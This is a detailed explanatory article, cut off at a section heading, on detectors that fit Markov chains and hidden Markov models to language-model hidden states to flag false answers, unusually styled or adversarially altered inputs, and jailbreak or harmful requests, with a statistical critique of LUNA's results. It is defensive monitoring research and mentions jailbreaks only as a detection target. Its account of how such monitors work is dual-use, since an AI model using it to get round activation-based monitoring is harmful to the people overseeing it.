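# Markov models of language-model hidden states for detecting hallucination and unsafe output

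## What are hidden states and Markov models, and what is to be detected?

A language model continues a text piece by piece, computing a long list of numbers for every piece it reads or writes. Since 2023, several research teams have tried to use these lists to detect false answers, strange or doctored inputs, and harmful requests and replies. They sort the lists into a manageable number of groups, record how a text moves from group to group, and summarise the movement in a Markov chain. A detector built on the chain flags a text if its path looks improbable or passes through groups that are common in false answers.

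Most of the experiments used publicly downloadable models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Those models are now small and old, and the scores in this literature apply to them rather than to current systems.

### Hidden states

The language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. *LUNA* (Song, Xie et al., 2023), one of the main detection frameworks, gives the example of a question about who is president of the USA. The model produces "Joe", then computes "Biden" from the question and "Joe", then produces a marker that ends the answer.

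The calculation runs through a stack of blocks, or layers. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a block as a map that takes one vector per token and returns one vector of the same length per token. Inside the block, a step called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from that token and all earlier ones. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", because the pronoun could refer to either at that point.

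A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer's block outputs for that token. A final step converts the last block's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The trace of a text is the sequence of hidden states over its tokens.

Traces are large. Meta's smallest Llama model, Llama-7B, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). That makes 131,072 numbers for every token, as Song and colleagues point out, so a 50-token answer produces about six and a half million. The 13-billion-parameter version has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168 for the larger of two new models. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) describes current frontier models as different from small open ones in width, depth and training data rather than in structure. The same method for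 building a detector should therefore still apply to them, though this is no evidence that the detector would work as well.

Running the detector requires access to the model's hidden states, which a user who sees only the finished text does not have. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced the PoLLMgraph detector in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, consider this a mild restriction because the companies that serve a model are usually responsible for catching its errors.

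### Markov chains and hidden Markov models

A Markov chain is a model of a sequence in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. It consists of a set of states, a starting probability for each, and a table of transition probabilities. In symbols, with q<sub>t</sub> for the state at step t,

P(q<sub>t</sub> | q<sub>1</sub>, …, q<sub>t−1</sub>) = P(q<sub>t</sub> | q<sub>t−1</sub>).

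Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, use Jason Eisner's example of a summer in which every day is either hot or cold. The first day is hot with probability 0.8. The table below gives the other numbers; its last three columns are used only in the second half of the example.

| Today | Tomorrow hot | Tomorrow cold | Eats 1 ice cream | Eats 2 | Eats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
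| Hot | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

We can use a Markov model to calculate the probability of a recorded weather sequence. For example, the sequence hot, hot, cold has probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192.

Now suppose the weather records are lost and only a diary survives, in which Eisner noted how many ice creams he ate each day. The weather still follows the chain, but the reader sees only the ice cream counts. This is a hidden Markov model (HMM), an unobserved Markov chain that emits one observable symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A diary that reads 3, 1, 3 could come from any of eight weather sequences. The most likely is hot, cold, hot, whose joint probability with the diary is (0.8 × 0.4) × (0.4 × 0.5) × (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.0128. Summing over all eight sequences gives the probability of the diary, about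 0.0286.

An HMM can therefore measure how likely a sequence of observations is and suggest which of its hidden states produced it. Its probability tables can be estimated from the diaries alone, without weather records. The standard method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make the observed diaries more likely.

In the detectors, each token corresponds to a day. A group of similar hidden states, called an abstract state, corresponds to the ice-cream count, because the analyst can observe it. The HMM assumes that an unobserved state lies behind it, corresponding to the weather. Textbooks call this unobserved state a hidden state too, which is confusing because the transformer's hidden states are visible to anyone who runs the model. Calling the HMM's unobserved state a "latent state" avoids the clash and reserves "hidden state" for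 a vector inside the network. The papers use these terms more loosely, and Zhu and colleagues write "latent states" for both.

### Why the chain is only a summary

A transformer's next token depends on more than the last state. Through attention, every hidden state depends on all the earlier text. Two answers can reach the same abstract state at their twentieth token and then diverge because their first nineteen tokens were different.

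A language model is exactly a Markov chain if the state is the entire context, as in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024). Adding a token is then a move from one context to another. A vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens give roughly T<sup>K</sup> states. With two tokens and a window of three there are 14 states, and the researchers could write out the full transition table for a toy model. For GPT-3 they put the number of possible transitions at about 10<sup>9632</sup>, far too many to estimate by counting in its 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens of training text. The clustered versions of LUNA are different and far coarser, with between 200 and 600 abstract states.

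Zhu and colleagues justify their Markov chain by pointing out that text generation is autoregressive, meaning that the model writes each token based on the ones before it. This argument is weak because each token depends on all the earlier tokens, whereas in a Markov chain over abstract states, the next state depends only on the current one.

Merging a Markov chain's states into groups adds a second approximation, because the sequence of groups may not itself be a Markov chain. It is one if the grouping is lumpable, meaning that any two states in the same group have the same probabilities of moving next into each of the groups. Otherwise, the next group can depend on earlier groups as well as the current one.

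The cold days in the example could be either mild or freezing, with an observer recording both as "not hot". If both kinds lead to a hot day with probability 0.3, merging them loses no information about whether the next day will be hot. But if mild days lead to a hot day half the time and freezing days hardly ever do, yesterday's weather helps predict tomorrow's even when today's label is known. This is because a "not hot" day just after a heatwave is probably mild, while one at the end of a long cold spell is probably freezing.

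In *The Critical Horizon*, a study of how to trace a final failure back to an earlier step in a long process, Emadi (2026) credits the lumpability condition to Kemeny and Snell (1960) and does not treat it as a serious obstacle. An analyst can always restore lumpability by splitting groups further, though this produces more groups. Emadi also bounds the effect when the condition holds only approximately. An error of 0.001 at each of 50 steps shifts the probabilities of the final outcomes by at most 0.1. At 0.01 per step, the bound reaches 1, the largest shift possible, so it guarantees nothing. The usual detectors group hidden states by how close their vectors are and do not check what tends to follow them, so nothing in the procedure keeps the error small.

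A rough summary may still separate true answers from false ones. The theory does not justify these detectors, so the case for them depends on how well they do this.

### Where the method comes from

The method was first developed for recurrent networks, for which the Markov assumption is more natural. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a single vector forward, so its next state depends only on its present state and the next input. Zhu and colleagues trace their approach to Giles and colleagues (1989) and Omlin and Giles (1996), who extracted finite state machines from such networks. These machines are small diagrams of states and arrows that mimic what the network does. DeepStellar (2019) fitted Markov chains to the states of recurrent networks to test them and detect adversarial inputs, and Marble (2020) used a similar model to assess their robustness. LUNA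 applied the idea to language models in 2023, and PoLLMgraph followed in 2024. Derui Zhu and Lei Ma worked on both, so the two are not independent. ReGA later applied state models to harmful requests and replies.

### The four targets and their labels

"Abnormal" text means four different things in this literature, and the labels that separate good from bad come from different places.

Hallucinations are the most studied target of detection. Song and colleagues use the word both for answers that contradict their source and for answers that nothing available can confirm, such as an unqualified prediction that the stock market will rise tomorrow. A person, a model or a test has to decide which answers are false. For TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Song and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 trained to judge truthfulness. Short programs can be judged more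 reliably because each problem comes with unit tests, and an answer counts as true only if it passes all of them. For summaries of code, they used GPT-3.5 to compare each summary with a reference. Zhu and colleagues fitted their detector to a small number of examples labelled by hand, and also relied on judging models for evaluation. Judging models make mistakes, and a detector trained on their labels will learn some of those mistakes.

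An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a system was fitted on. Language models train on so much text, often undisclosed, that it is hard to find text that is certainly new to them. Song and colleagues use unusual style instead. They take 873 ordinary sentences from a sentiment-analysis dataset and 8,730 versions of such sentences in other styles, such as Shakespearean. Each sentence's label is the collection it came from, so no one has to judge it.

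Adversarially altered inputs are texts that someone has changed slightly, for example by swapping a word, to make a model go wrong. The test set, AdvGLUE++, contains 11,484 items from three language tasks and five attack methods. Items are again labelled by their origin, so a Shakespearean or altered sentence counts as abnormal even if the model classifies it correctly. A high score on these two targets therefore shows that the detector recognises unusual inputs, not that it predicts errors.

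The last target is harmful content in the request or the reply. Some requests are openly harmful, while others are jailbreaks, prompts written to get an answer the model would normally refuse. Researchers can label a request as harmful or harmless by the dataset it comes from, but a person or a model must judge the reply, because a harmful request may well get a refusal.

For all four targets, the label applies to a whole text, while each hidden state corresponds to a single token. A false answer of twenty tokens may contain only one wrong token, but a detector builder who is scoring abstract states gives all twenty the label "false". The builder can find out which states are associated with errors only by comparing many answers.

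### AUROC

Most of the results are AUROCs, or areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad examples a detector catches against the share of good ones it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a random bad example as worse than a random good one.

Suppose a detector gives three false answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives three true answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each false answer with each true one makes nine pairs. The false answer has the higher score in eight of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. A perfect detector would reach 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

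The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all six by ten would not change it. Researchers can therefore use it to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. For the same reason, it does not determine which score should trigger an alarm, or how many alarms would be false when bad answers are rare.

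## How are activations turned into a Markov chain?

LUNA, PoLLMgraph and ReGA build their Markov models in much the same way. They record the sequence of activation vectors for each labelled text, compress the vectors, group them into abstract states, count the transitions between states and score the states. Every step has settings to choose, and these matter a good deal because labelled texts are usually scarce.

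### Recording the traces

The first setting is which layer the activations come from. Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, use the middle layer, which is layer 16 in a model with 32. They argue that early layers hold only low-level features of the text, while late layers may already reflect the choice between answering and refusing. That argument is specific to harmful requests. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, uses the last layer.

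The builder also has to decide which tokens to record. One records the answer's tokens to catch a false answer, and the input's tokens to catch an altered input. Wei and colleagues check the request before the model replies, then check the request and reply together.

*How Hard Does It Think?* assigns one state to each reasoning step instead of each token. To represent a step as a vector, it computes the dot products between the hidden states of the step's tokens and takes the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Using steps makes traces much shorter, since twenty steps give 19 transitions even if they contain thousands of tokens.

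### Principal component analysis

A vector of 4,096 numbers is awkward to group, so the builder usually compresses it by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA looks for the directions in which the recorded vectors differ most. The first direction, r<sub>1</sub>, is the one along which they have the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. In matrix terms, the directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix

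C = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (h<sub>i</sub> − μ)(h<sub>i</sub> − μ)<sup>T</sup>,

where h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>n</sub> are the hidden states and μ is their mean. Keeping K directions replaces each hidden state h with K numbers:

z = (r<sub>1</sub>·(h − μ), …, r<sub>K</sub>·(h − μ)).

PCA does not use the labels. Suppose the topic of a sentence shifts its hidden state by up to 10 units in one direction, while its truth shifts it by 1 unit in another. PCA with a single component would keep the topic direction and discard the truth direction. Wei and colleagues say that PCA finds the directions that best separate safe inputs from harmful ones, but this holds only if safety is a main source of variation in the reference data. It may well be in their data, which contrasts everyday questions with openly harmful requests, but true and false answers to the same kind of question differ less obviously.

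It is unclear how many components a builder needs. Song and colleagues found that detection was poor with one component but showed no trend between 10 components and the full vector. Zhu and colleagues found that detection kept improving up to about 1,024 components. The two groups tested different detectors on different models, which may explain the disagreement.

### Dividing the space

The builder now divides the compressed space into abstract states. The simplest way is a grid. Each dimension is cut into m equal intervals, and vectors that fall into the same interval in every dimension share a state. The interval number in dimension k is

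⌊m (z<sub>k</sub> − min<sub>k</sub>) / (max<sub>k</sub> − min<sub>k</sub>)⌋,

with the maximum itself counted in the last interval. This gives m<sup>K</sup> cells, whether or not any vector falls into them.

K-means puts the states where the data are. It starts with N provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make the total squared distance from the vectors to their centres,

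Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖z<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>a(i)</sub>‖²,

as small as possible, where a(i) is the centre assigned to vector i. A new vector takes the state of its nearest centre.

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) treats the data as N overlapping clouds, each with its own centre μ<sub>j</sub>, shape Σ<sub>j</sub> and weight π<sub>j</sub>:

p(z) = Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub> N(z; μ<sub>j</sub>, Σ<sub>j</sub>).

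A Gaussian mixture model assigns each vector to the cluster most likely to have produced it. The clusters can be wide, narrow or tilted, whereas K-means considers only the distance to each cluster's center. For vectors with 1,024 dimensions, fully describing the shape of one cluster takes 524,800 numbers, so the builder needs to restrict the shapes.

| Framework | Components kept | Partition | Abstract states |
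|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA, grid | 3, 5 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per dimension | 125 to about 577 billion |
| LUNA, clusters | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | K-means or GMM | 200, 400 or 600 |
| PoLLMgraph | 1,024 by default | Grid or GMM | 250 by default |
| ReGA | 8 by default | K-means | 32 by default |

Song and colleagues also tried grid states that span two or three successive tokens. With a span of two, the trace AABB becomes AA, AB, BB. Each transition then depends on one more earlier token, but ten cells give a hundred possible pairs.

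### Counting transitions and scoring states

Each text is now a sequence of abstract states. If c<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times state j directly follows state i, the estimated transition probability is

P(j | i) = c<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> c<sub>ik</sub>.

The score of a state is the share of its visits that came from good texts:

u(i) = good visits to i / all visits to i.

In an example with three states (A, B and C), three short true answers give the traces AABB, ABBB and AAAB, and three short false ones give ACCB, ACBC and AACC.

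| State | Visits from true answers | Visits from false answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The next table gives a separate chain for each kind of answer. The moves B → A and C → A never occur.

| Transition | Count, true | Probability, true | Count, false | Probability, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A → B | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
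| A → C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B → B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B → C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C → B | 0 | undefined | 2 | 0.5 |
| C → C | 0 | undefined | 2 | 0.5 |

The frameworks use these numbers differently. To find false answers, Song and colleagues average the state scores along the trace. To find unusual or altered inputs, they average the transition probabilities instead, because a rare transition suggests text unlike the reference data. Wei and colleagues add state scores and transition probabilities together, counting transitions only in safe texts. The Markov version of PoLLMgraph fits one chain to true answers and one to false answers, and applies Bayes' theorem to find which is more likely to have produced the new trace:

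P(y | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>n</sub>) ∝ P(y) P(o<sub>1</sub> | y) ∏<sub>t=2</sub><sup>n</sup> P(o<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t−1</sub>, y),

where y is the label, true or false, and o<sub>t</sub> is the abstract state at token t.

State scores also depend on the mix of reference data. Wei and colleagues' default set has four safe texts for every harmful one, so a state that both kinds reach at the same rate would score 0.8 rather than 0.5.

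### Unseen transitions and smoothing

Suppose a new answer gives the trace ACBB. Its mean state score is (0.60 + 0 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.525, which is not very informative. In the chain fitted on true answers, the step from A to C has probability 0 because no true answer made it, so any product that includes this step is also 0. The probability of the next step, from C to B, is undefined because no true answer visited C, so the formula divides zero by zero.

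The chain fitted on false answers also gives ACBB a probability of zero, because no false answer moved from B to B. With both probabilities at zero, Bayes' theorem can't be used to classify the answer as true or false. Each chain was fitted on only nine transitions, so a move that doesn't appear among them may still be possible.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small number α to every count before dividing. With m states,

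P(j | i) = (c<sub>ij</sub> + α) / (Σ<sub>k</sub> c<sub>ik</sub> + αm).

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this method with α = 1, but fits Markov chains to the recorded actions of AI agents rather than to hidden states. Its denominator has m + 2 instead of m because each state can also lead to success or failure.

With α = 1, the three transitions in ACBB have probability 1/9 × 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.025 under the true chain and 4/7 × 3/7 × 1/4 ≈ 0.061 under the false one. All six reference traces start with A, so the starting probabilities cancel. If true and false answers are equally common, the new answer is false with probability 0.061 / (0.061 + 0.025) ≈ 0.71. With α = 0.1, this probability is 0.84. The answer looks false in both cases, but the confidence depends considerably on α, which is largely up to the builder.

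LUNA and ReGA average or add transition probabilities, so a zero lowers the score without cancelling the effect of the other transitions. Empty rows such as C's still need a rule for handling them. Two papers on recurrent networks, *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022) and *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), build a separate transition table for every word, which makes this problem worse. Both create extra sample texts to reduce the number of gaps and then fill in the rows that are still missing. Wei and colleagues rule out word-by-word tables for language models because the vocabulary is too large.

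### Fitting a hidden Markov model

The latent states of an HMM are not observed, so transitions between them cannot be counted directly. The Baum–Welch algorithm uses fractional counts instead.

The algorithm uses its current guess at the probabilities to calculate how likely each latent state is at each position, given the whole trace. In the ice-cream example, given the diary 3, 1, 3, the middle day is cold with probability 0.60 and hot with probability 0.40, so the algorithm counts it as 0.60 of a cold day with one ice cream and 0.40 of a hot one. It counts transitions in the same way, dividing each step among the possible pairs of latent states.

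It then adds up the fractions and divides, just as with ordinary counts:

new P(j | i) = expected moves from i to j / expected moves out of i,

new P(symbol | i) = expected visits to i that emit the symbol / expected visits to i.

For this one diary, the expected number of cold days is 0.06 + 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.84. The probability of eating exactly one ice cream on a cold day rises from the initial guess of 0.5 to 0.60 / 0.84, or about 0.71. The algorithm repeats both steps with the new numbers until they barely change, though the result may depend on the initial guess.

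Baum–Welch does not use labels either, so the latent states represent whatever patterns help predict the traces, and the builder has to connect them to truth or falsehood afterwards. Song and colleagues found that the plain chain matched or beat the HMM on most of their measures. They suspect that adding a second layer of states on top of the abstract ones loses information.

### Too little data for the table

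A grid with 10 intervals in each of 10 dimensions has 10 billion cells. Zhu and colleagues report results with 82 labelled answers. If each answer has 30 tokens, there are 2,460 hidden states, which can occupy at most one cell in four million.

Hidden states are not spread evenly, so new ones may still land in cells that contain reference data. An empty cell has no score and no transitions. If a new state lands in one, the builder can give it a neutral score, use the values from the nearest occupied cell, or treat it as a warning. A warning makes sense for a detector of unusual text, but a true answer on a new topic could also trigger it. Clustering avoids empty cells because every vector has a nearest centre, but it can hide the problem, since a vector far from all the reference data still gets a state and a score.

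Transitions are still scarce after clustering. A chain with 250 states has 250 × 250 = 62,500 transition probabilities. The 82 answers contain only 82 × 29 = 2,378 transitions, so at least 96% of the probabilities must be zero even if no transition occurs twice. Using separate chains for true and false answers doubles the number of probabilities without adding any data. PoLLMgraph's default HMM, with 250 abstract and 100 latent states, is smaller but still has 10,000 transition and 25,000 emission probabilities.

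Smoothing cannot make up for the missing data. The 250 states average about 9.5 observed departures each, and add-one smoothing adds 250 artificial departures to each state. For a state with the average number of departures, the estimated probability of a transition observed 3 times drops from 0.32 to 0.015, and the whole row becomes almost uniform. Adding a smaller constant α to each count would preserve more of the data, including its random variation.

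The shortage also makes it hard to check whether one step of memory is enough. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares one-step with two-step memory using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favors a better fit but adds a penalty of 2 points for every extra parameter. With 250 states, two-step memory needs about 15.5 million more parameters, which adds 31 million points to its penalty. A better fit to 2,378 transitions could offset at most about 26,000 of those points, so AIC would favor one-step memory whatever the data looked like.

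State scores need far less data, since there are only 250 of them. Any text the model processes yields transitions, so a builder could fit the abstraction on thousands of unlabelled texts and save the labelled ones for scoring. This would not work for separate true and false chains, which need labels from the start.

### Many states or few

With too few states, good and bad texts look alike. If the example had merged C into B, the suspicious trace ACBB would have become ABBB, which is identical to one of the true answers. Two of the three false answers would have become ABBB as well.

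With too many states, the scores are mostly noise. The standard error of a share p estimated from n independent visits is √(p(1 − p)/n). Spreading 2,460 tokens over 250 states gives about 10 visits each, so a state whose real score is 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16. With 25 states, this falls to about 0.05. Both figures understate the error because tokens from the same answer share a label and are not independent.

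Detection tests show the same trade-off. Song and colleagues found that detectors based on K-means and Gaussian mixtures improved up to about 1,000 states and then declined, while grid-based detectors eventually did no better than chance. Zhu and colleagues also found that more states helped, and that Gaussian mixtures outperformed K-means above 150 states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses the number of states without labels, using the silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other one. This favours compact, distinct clusters, which may not separate true answers from false ones.

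Song and colleagues also looked for measures that would identify a good abstraction before anyone used it as a detector. Four of them bear directly on the trade-off:

- Succinctness is the number of abstract states divided by the number of hidden states. The example has 3 states for 24 tokens, or 0.125. Lower is better in principle, but a model with a single state would be the most succinct and would tell the user nothing.
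- Coverage, despite its name, measures how much of the test data is unseen, so lower is better. For clusters, a vector is unseen if it lies further from its centre than the most distant reference vector. For grids, it must fall outside the grid altogether. An empty cell inside the grid does not count, which flatters very large grids.
- Sensitivity is the share of hidden states that change abstract state after a small disturbance. Finer partitions have more boundaries to cross.
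- Perplexity measures how surprising a trace is to the chain. It is the inverse of the average transition probability, using the geometric mean. With add-one smoothing, the true answer AABB has a perplexity of 1.97 under the true chain, and ACBB has 3.43. The measure used to compare abstractions is the gap in perplexity between normal and abnormal texts.

No partition method was best on everything. K-means did well on succinctness and coverage for TruthfulQA and the sentences in unusual styles, but relatively badly for the adversarially altered inputs. Perplexity was higher in tasks where the detector relied on transitions than in tasks where it relied on state scores.

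Song and colleagues tested whether these measures predict detection performance by correlating each one with AUROC across their settings, separately for ten combinations of task and model.

| Measure | Lowest correlation with AUROC | Highest correlation with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | −0.38 | 0.48 |
| Coverage | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| Perplexity gap | −0.08 | 0.90 |

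Sensitivity predicts almost nothing about detection performance. The relationship between succinctness and performance depends on the task. On all four coding tasks, settings with relatively more states tended to detect better (correlations of 0.30 to 0.48), while for unusual and altered inputs to Alpaca-7B, settings with fewer states did (−0.35 and −0.38). A builder therefore cannot assume that the best number of states for one task will suit another.

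The perplexity gap looks much better, with a positive correlation in nine of the ten cases. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that chains that closely imitate the language model make better detectors. But the gap measures how differently the chain scores normal and abnormal texts, and computing it requires labels for both. For unusual and altered inputs, the detector's own score is an average of the same transition probabilities, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

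## How does LUNA find false, unusual and adversarial text?

LUNA gives each text a single number, an average taken along its trace, and treats a low number as a warning. To find false answers, it averages the state scores:

S = (1/n) Σ<sub>t=1</sub><sup>n</sup> u(o<sub>t</sub>),

where u(o<sub>t</sub>) is the score of the abstract state at token t. To find inputs in an unusual style or with adversarial changes, it averages the transition probabilities:

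S = (1/(n − 1)) Σ<sub>t=1</sub><sup>n−1</sup> P(o<sub>t+1</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>).

An average dilutes isolated errors. If a 50-token answer passes through one state with a score of 0.01 and 49 states with a score of 0.70, its mean is 0.686, barely below the 0.70 it would have if every state scored 0.70. A single wrong date in a long paragraph will therefore go unnoticed unless it also affects the states around it.

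### Two worked examples

Song and colleagues illustrate the first rule with the question "Which is denser, water vapor or air?" The model answers that water vapor is denser, which is false. The trace begins with states 199 and 5, which score 0.12 and 0.23, and ends with states 159 and 4, which score 0.01 and 0.15. The trace's mean score is 0.04, so they classify the answer as abnormal. The model enters state 159 at the word "denser", which they take as the point where the answer goes wrong.

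The score of 0.01 means only that nearly all the reference answers that passed through state 159 were false, so it may not be due to the word "denser", even though that word makes the sentence false. Every token takes its answer's label, so a state can get a low score just because it is common at the start of answers to hard questions. The first state already has a score of 0.12, before the model has written anything untrue, so part of the low average may come from the question.

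The arithmetic is also a little odd. The four published scores add up to 0.51, so a mean of 0.04 requires at least 13 tokens, even if all the others score zero. A six-word answer probably has fewer. Either the trace includes some of the question or the numbers are only illustrative.

The example for the second rule is a sentence rewritten in Shakespearean style. Its trace runs from state 6 to state 10 with falling transition probabilities, which average 0.34, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary sentence. Song and colleagues note that the rewrite also changed the sentence's sentiment, so the lower score may partly reflect a change of meaning. Most pairs are much harder to separate than this one. Even the best detector for this task on the same kind of model, Alpaca-7B, ranks a restyled sentence below an ordinary one only 65% of the time.

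### The experiments

In the first version of the paper, Song and colleagues tested only Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-7B that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. The 2024 revision added two of Meta's models, Llama2-7B and CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, which is designed for programming. All three date from 2023.

The revision uses seven datasets, which give ten combinations of task and model. Alpaca and Llama2 each process the restyled sentences, the adversarially altered inputs and the TruthfulQA questions. CodeLlama writes short programs for HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (399 problems), and summarises code from CodeSearchNet and TL-CodeSum (5,000 examples each).

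For each combination, Song and colleagues tried 180 settings, varying the number of principal components, the way of dividing the space, the number of states and the type of Markov model. Of these, 45 use a plain Markov chain and 135 use an HMM. The whole study took more than 6,300 hours of computing.

LUNA first tested whether normal and abnormal texts differ in their transition probabilities. It used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values from one group tend to be larger than values from the other. A setting passed if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than one time in twenty if the groups were alike. The table shows the share of settings that passed, followed by the detection results.

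| Task | Model | Settings that passed | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual style | Llama2 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial changes | Alpaca | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial changes | Llama2 | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | Alpaca | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
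| MBPP | CodeLlama | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| TL-CodeSum | CodeLlama | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Song and colleagues count LUNA as effective if its AUROC is above 0.5, the level of chance, and it meets this low standard on every task. Most of the mean AUROCs lie between 0.6 and 0.7, so a typical setting ranks a bad text below a good one about two-thirds of the time.

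The LUNA paper attributes the poor results for unusual style on Alpaca to the restyled sentences differing only slightly from the originals. This is true of some of them. QCRI's *Decoding Trust*, a guide from the Qatar Computing Research Institute to the benchmark that supplied the sentences, describes ten kinds of rewriting. One swaps in Shakespearean words, such as "doth" for "do", while another just adds misspellings and extra spaces. But the best setting for Llama2 reached 0.85 on the same sentences, so the difficulty must depend on the language model or the abstraction as well as on the text.

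### How much the significance test shows

If normal and abnormal texts did not differ, about 5% of settings would pass the test by chance. Between 20% and 64% passed, which suggests that the transitions carry some information about all the targets.

The test was probably too easy to pass, however. For TruthfulQA on Alpaca, one randomly chosen setting gave a p-value of about 10<sup>−206</sup>. If the test had compared one number for each of the 817 answers, a difference equivalent to an AUROC of 0.71 would have given a p-value of around 10<sup>−25</sup> at best. Song and colleagues almost certainly counted every transition as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is because transitions within one answer are related. Even with such an easy test, four out of five settings failed it on this task.

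The test's pass rate is also a poor guide to how well detection works on a task. TL-CodeSum has the highest mean AUROC with a pass rate of 35%, while unusual style on Alpaca has the lowest mean with a pass rate of 51%. Song and colleagues do note that HumanEval has both the highest pass rate and the highest single AUROC. One reason for the weak relationship may be that the test uses transition probabilities, while the detectors of false answers use state scores.

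The test also affects the means in the table, which, according to the 2024 version, cover only the settings that passed it. For unusual and altered inputs, this comes close to selecting settings by their results, because the Mann–Whitney statistic is the AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs. If the settings that failed were no better than chance, including them would lower the mean for adversarial changes on Alpaca from 0.59 to about 0.55.

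The first version of the paper gives the same figures for Alpaca but says that they cover all 180 settings. The two descriptions cannot both be right, so it is unclear whether the Alpaca means cover every setting tried or only a favourable subset.

### Why the gap between mean and best matters

For adversarial changes on Alpaca, a user who picks one of the included settings at random can expect roughly the mean AUROC of 0.59. Getting the best AUROC, 0.83, would require knowing in advance which setting will work.

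In practice, a detector with an AUROC of 0.59 is nearly useless, while one with 0.83 is fairly good. Suppose the scores of normal and altered inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of normal inputs. The first detector would then catch about 17% of the altered inputs, and the second about 53%.

Song and colleagues rank the settings by their reported AUROCs and describe no separate data for choosing between them. They split the two code-summary datasets into training, validation and test portions, but do not say they used the validation portion to choose a setting. As far as the paper shows, the best figures are therefore the highest of many test results, chosen after the results were known.

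Picking the highest result tends to exaggerate performance because that result is usually high partly by luck. Suppose all 180 settings had a true AUROC of 0.65, and the limited number of test texts gave each measurement an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest of the 180 results would then be about 0.76 on average. LUNA tests all settings for a task on the same texts, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration should be smaller.

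HumanEval has only 164 problems, so AUROCs measured on it are imprecise. Even if Song and colleagues had tested on all of them and half the programs were wrong, an AUROC of 0.69 would have a standard error of about 0.04. With a fifth of the problems held out for testing, it would be about 0.09. The best result, 0.90, is about five standard deviations above the mean of 0.69, since the standard deviation across settings is only 0.04. The top five settings all score between 0.88 and 0.90, so nearly all the others must be close to 0.69.

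For adversarial changes there is far more data, so luck is a less likely explanation. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.83 would be about 0.01. The top five settings on both models also all use a grid, probably because a small change to the input can move a hidden state into a grid cell with little or no reference data, whereas the shifted state would stay within a large cluster.

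The best setting for detecting unusual style uses a Gaussian mixture on both models, as do three of the top five settings. These results do not clearly support Song and colleagues' conclusion that grids also suit this task.

Even if the differences between settings are real, the user still has to choose one. On Llama2, three of the top five settings for adversarial changes use the same grid, with 15 intervals in each of five dimensions. These three can differ only in whether a state spans one, two or three tokens. Their AUROCs are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.71, so the best span scores at least 0.08 higher than the other two.

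### Choosing a setting by quality metrics

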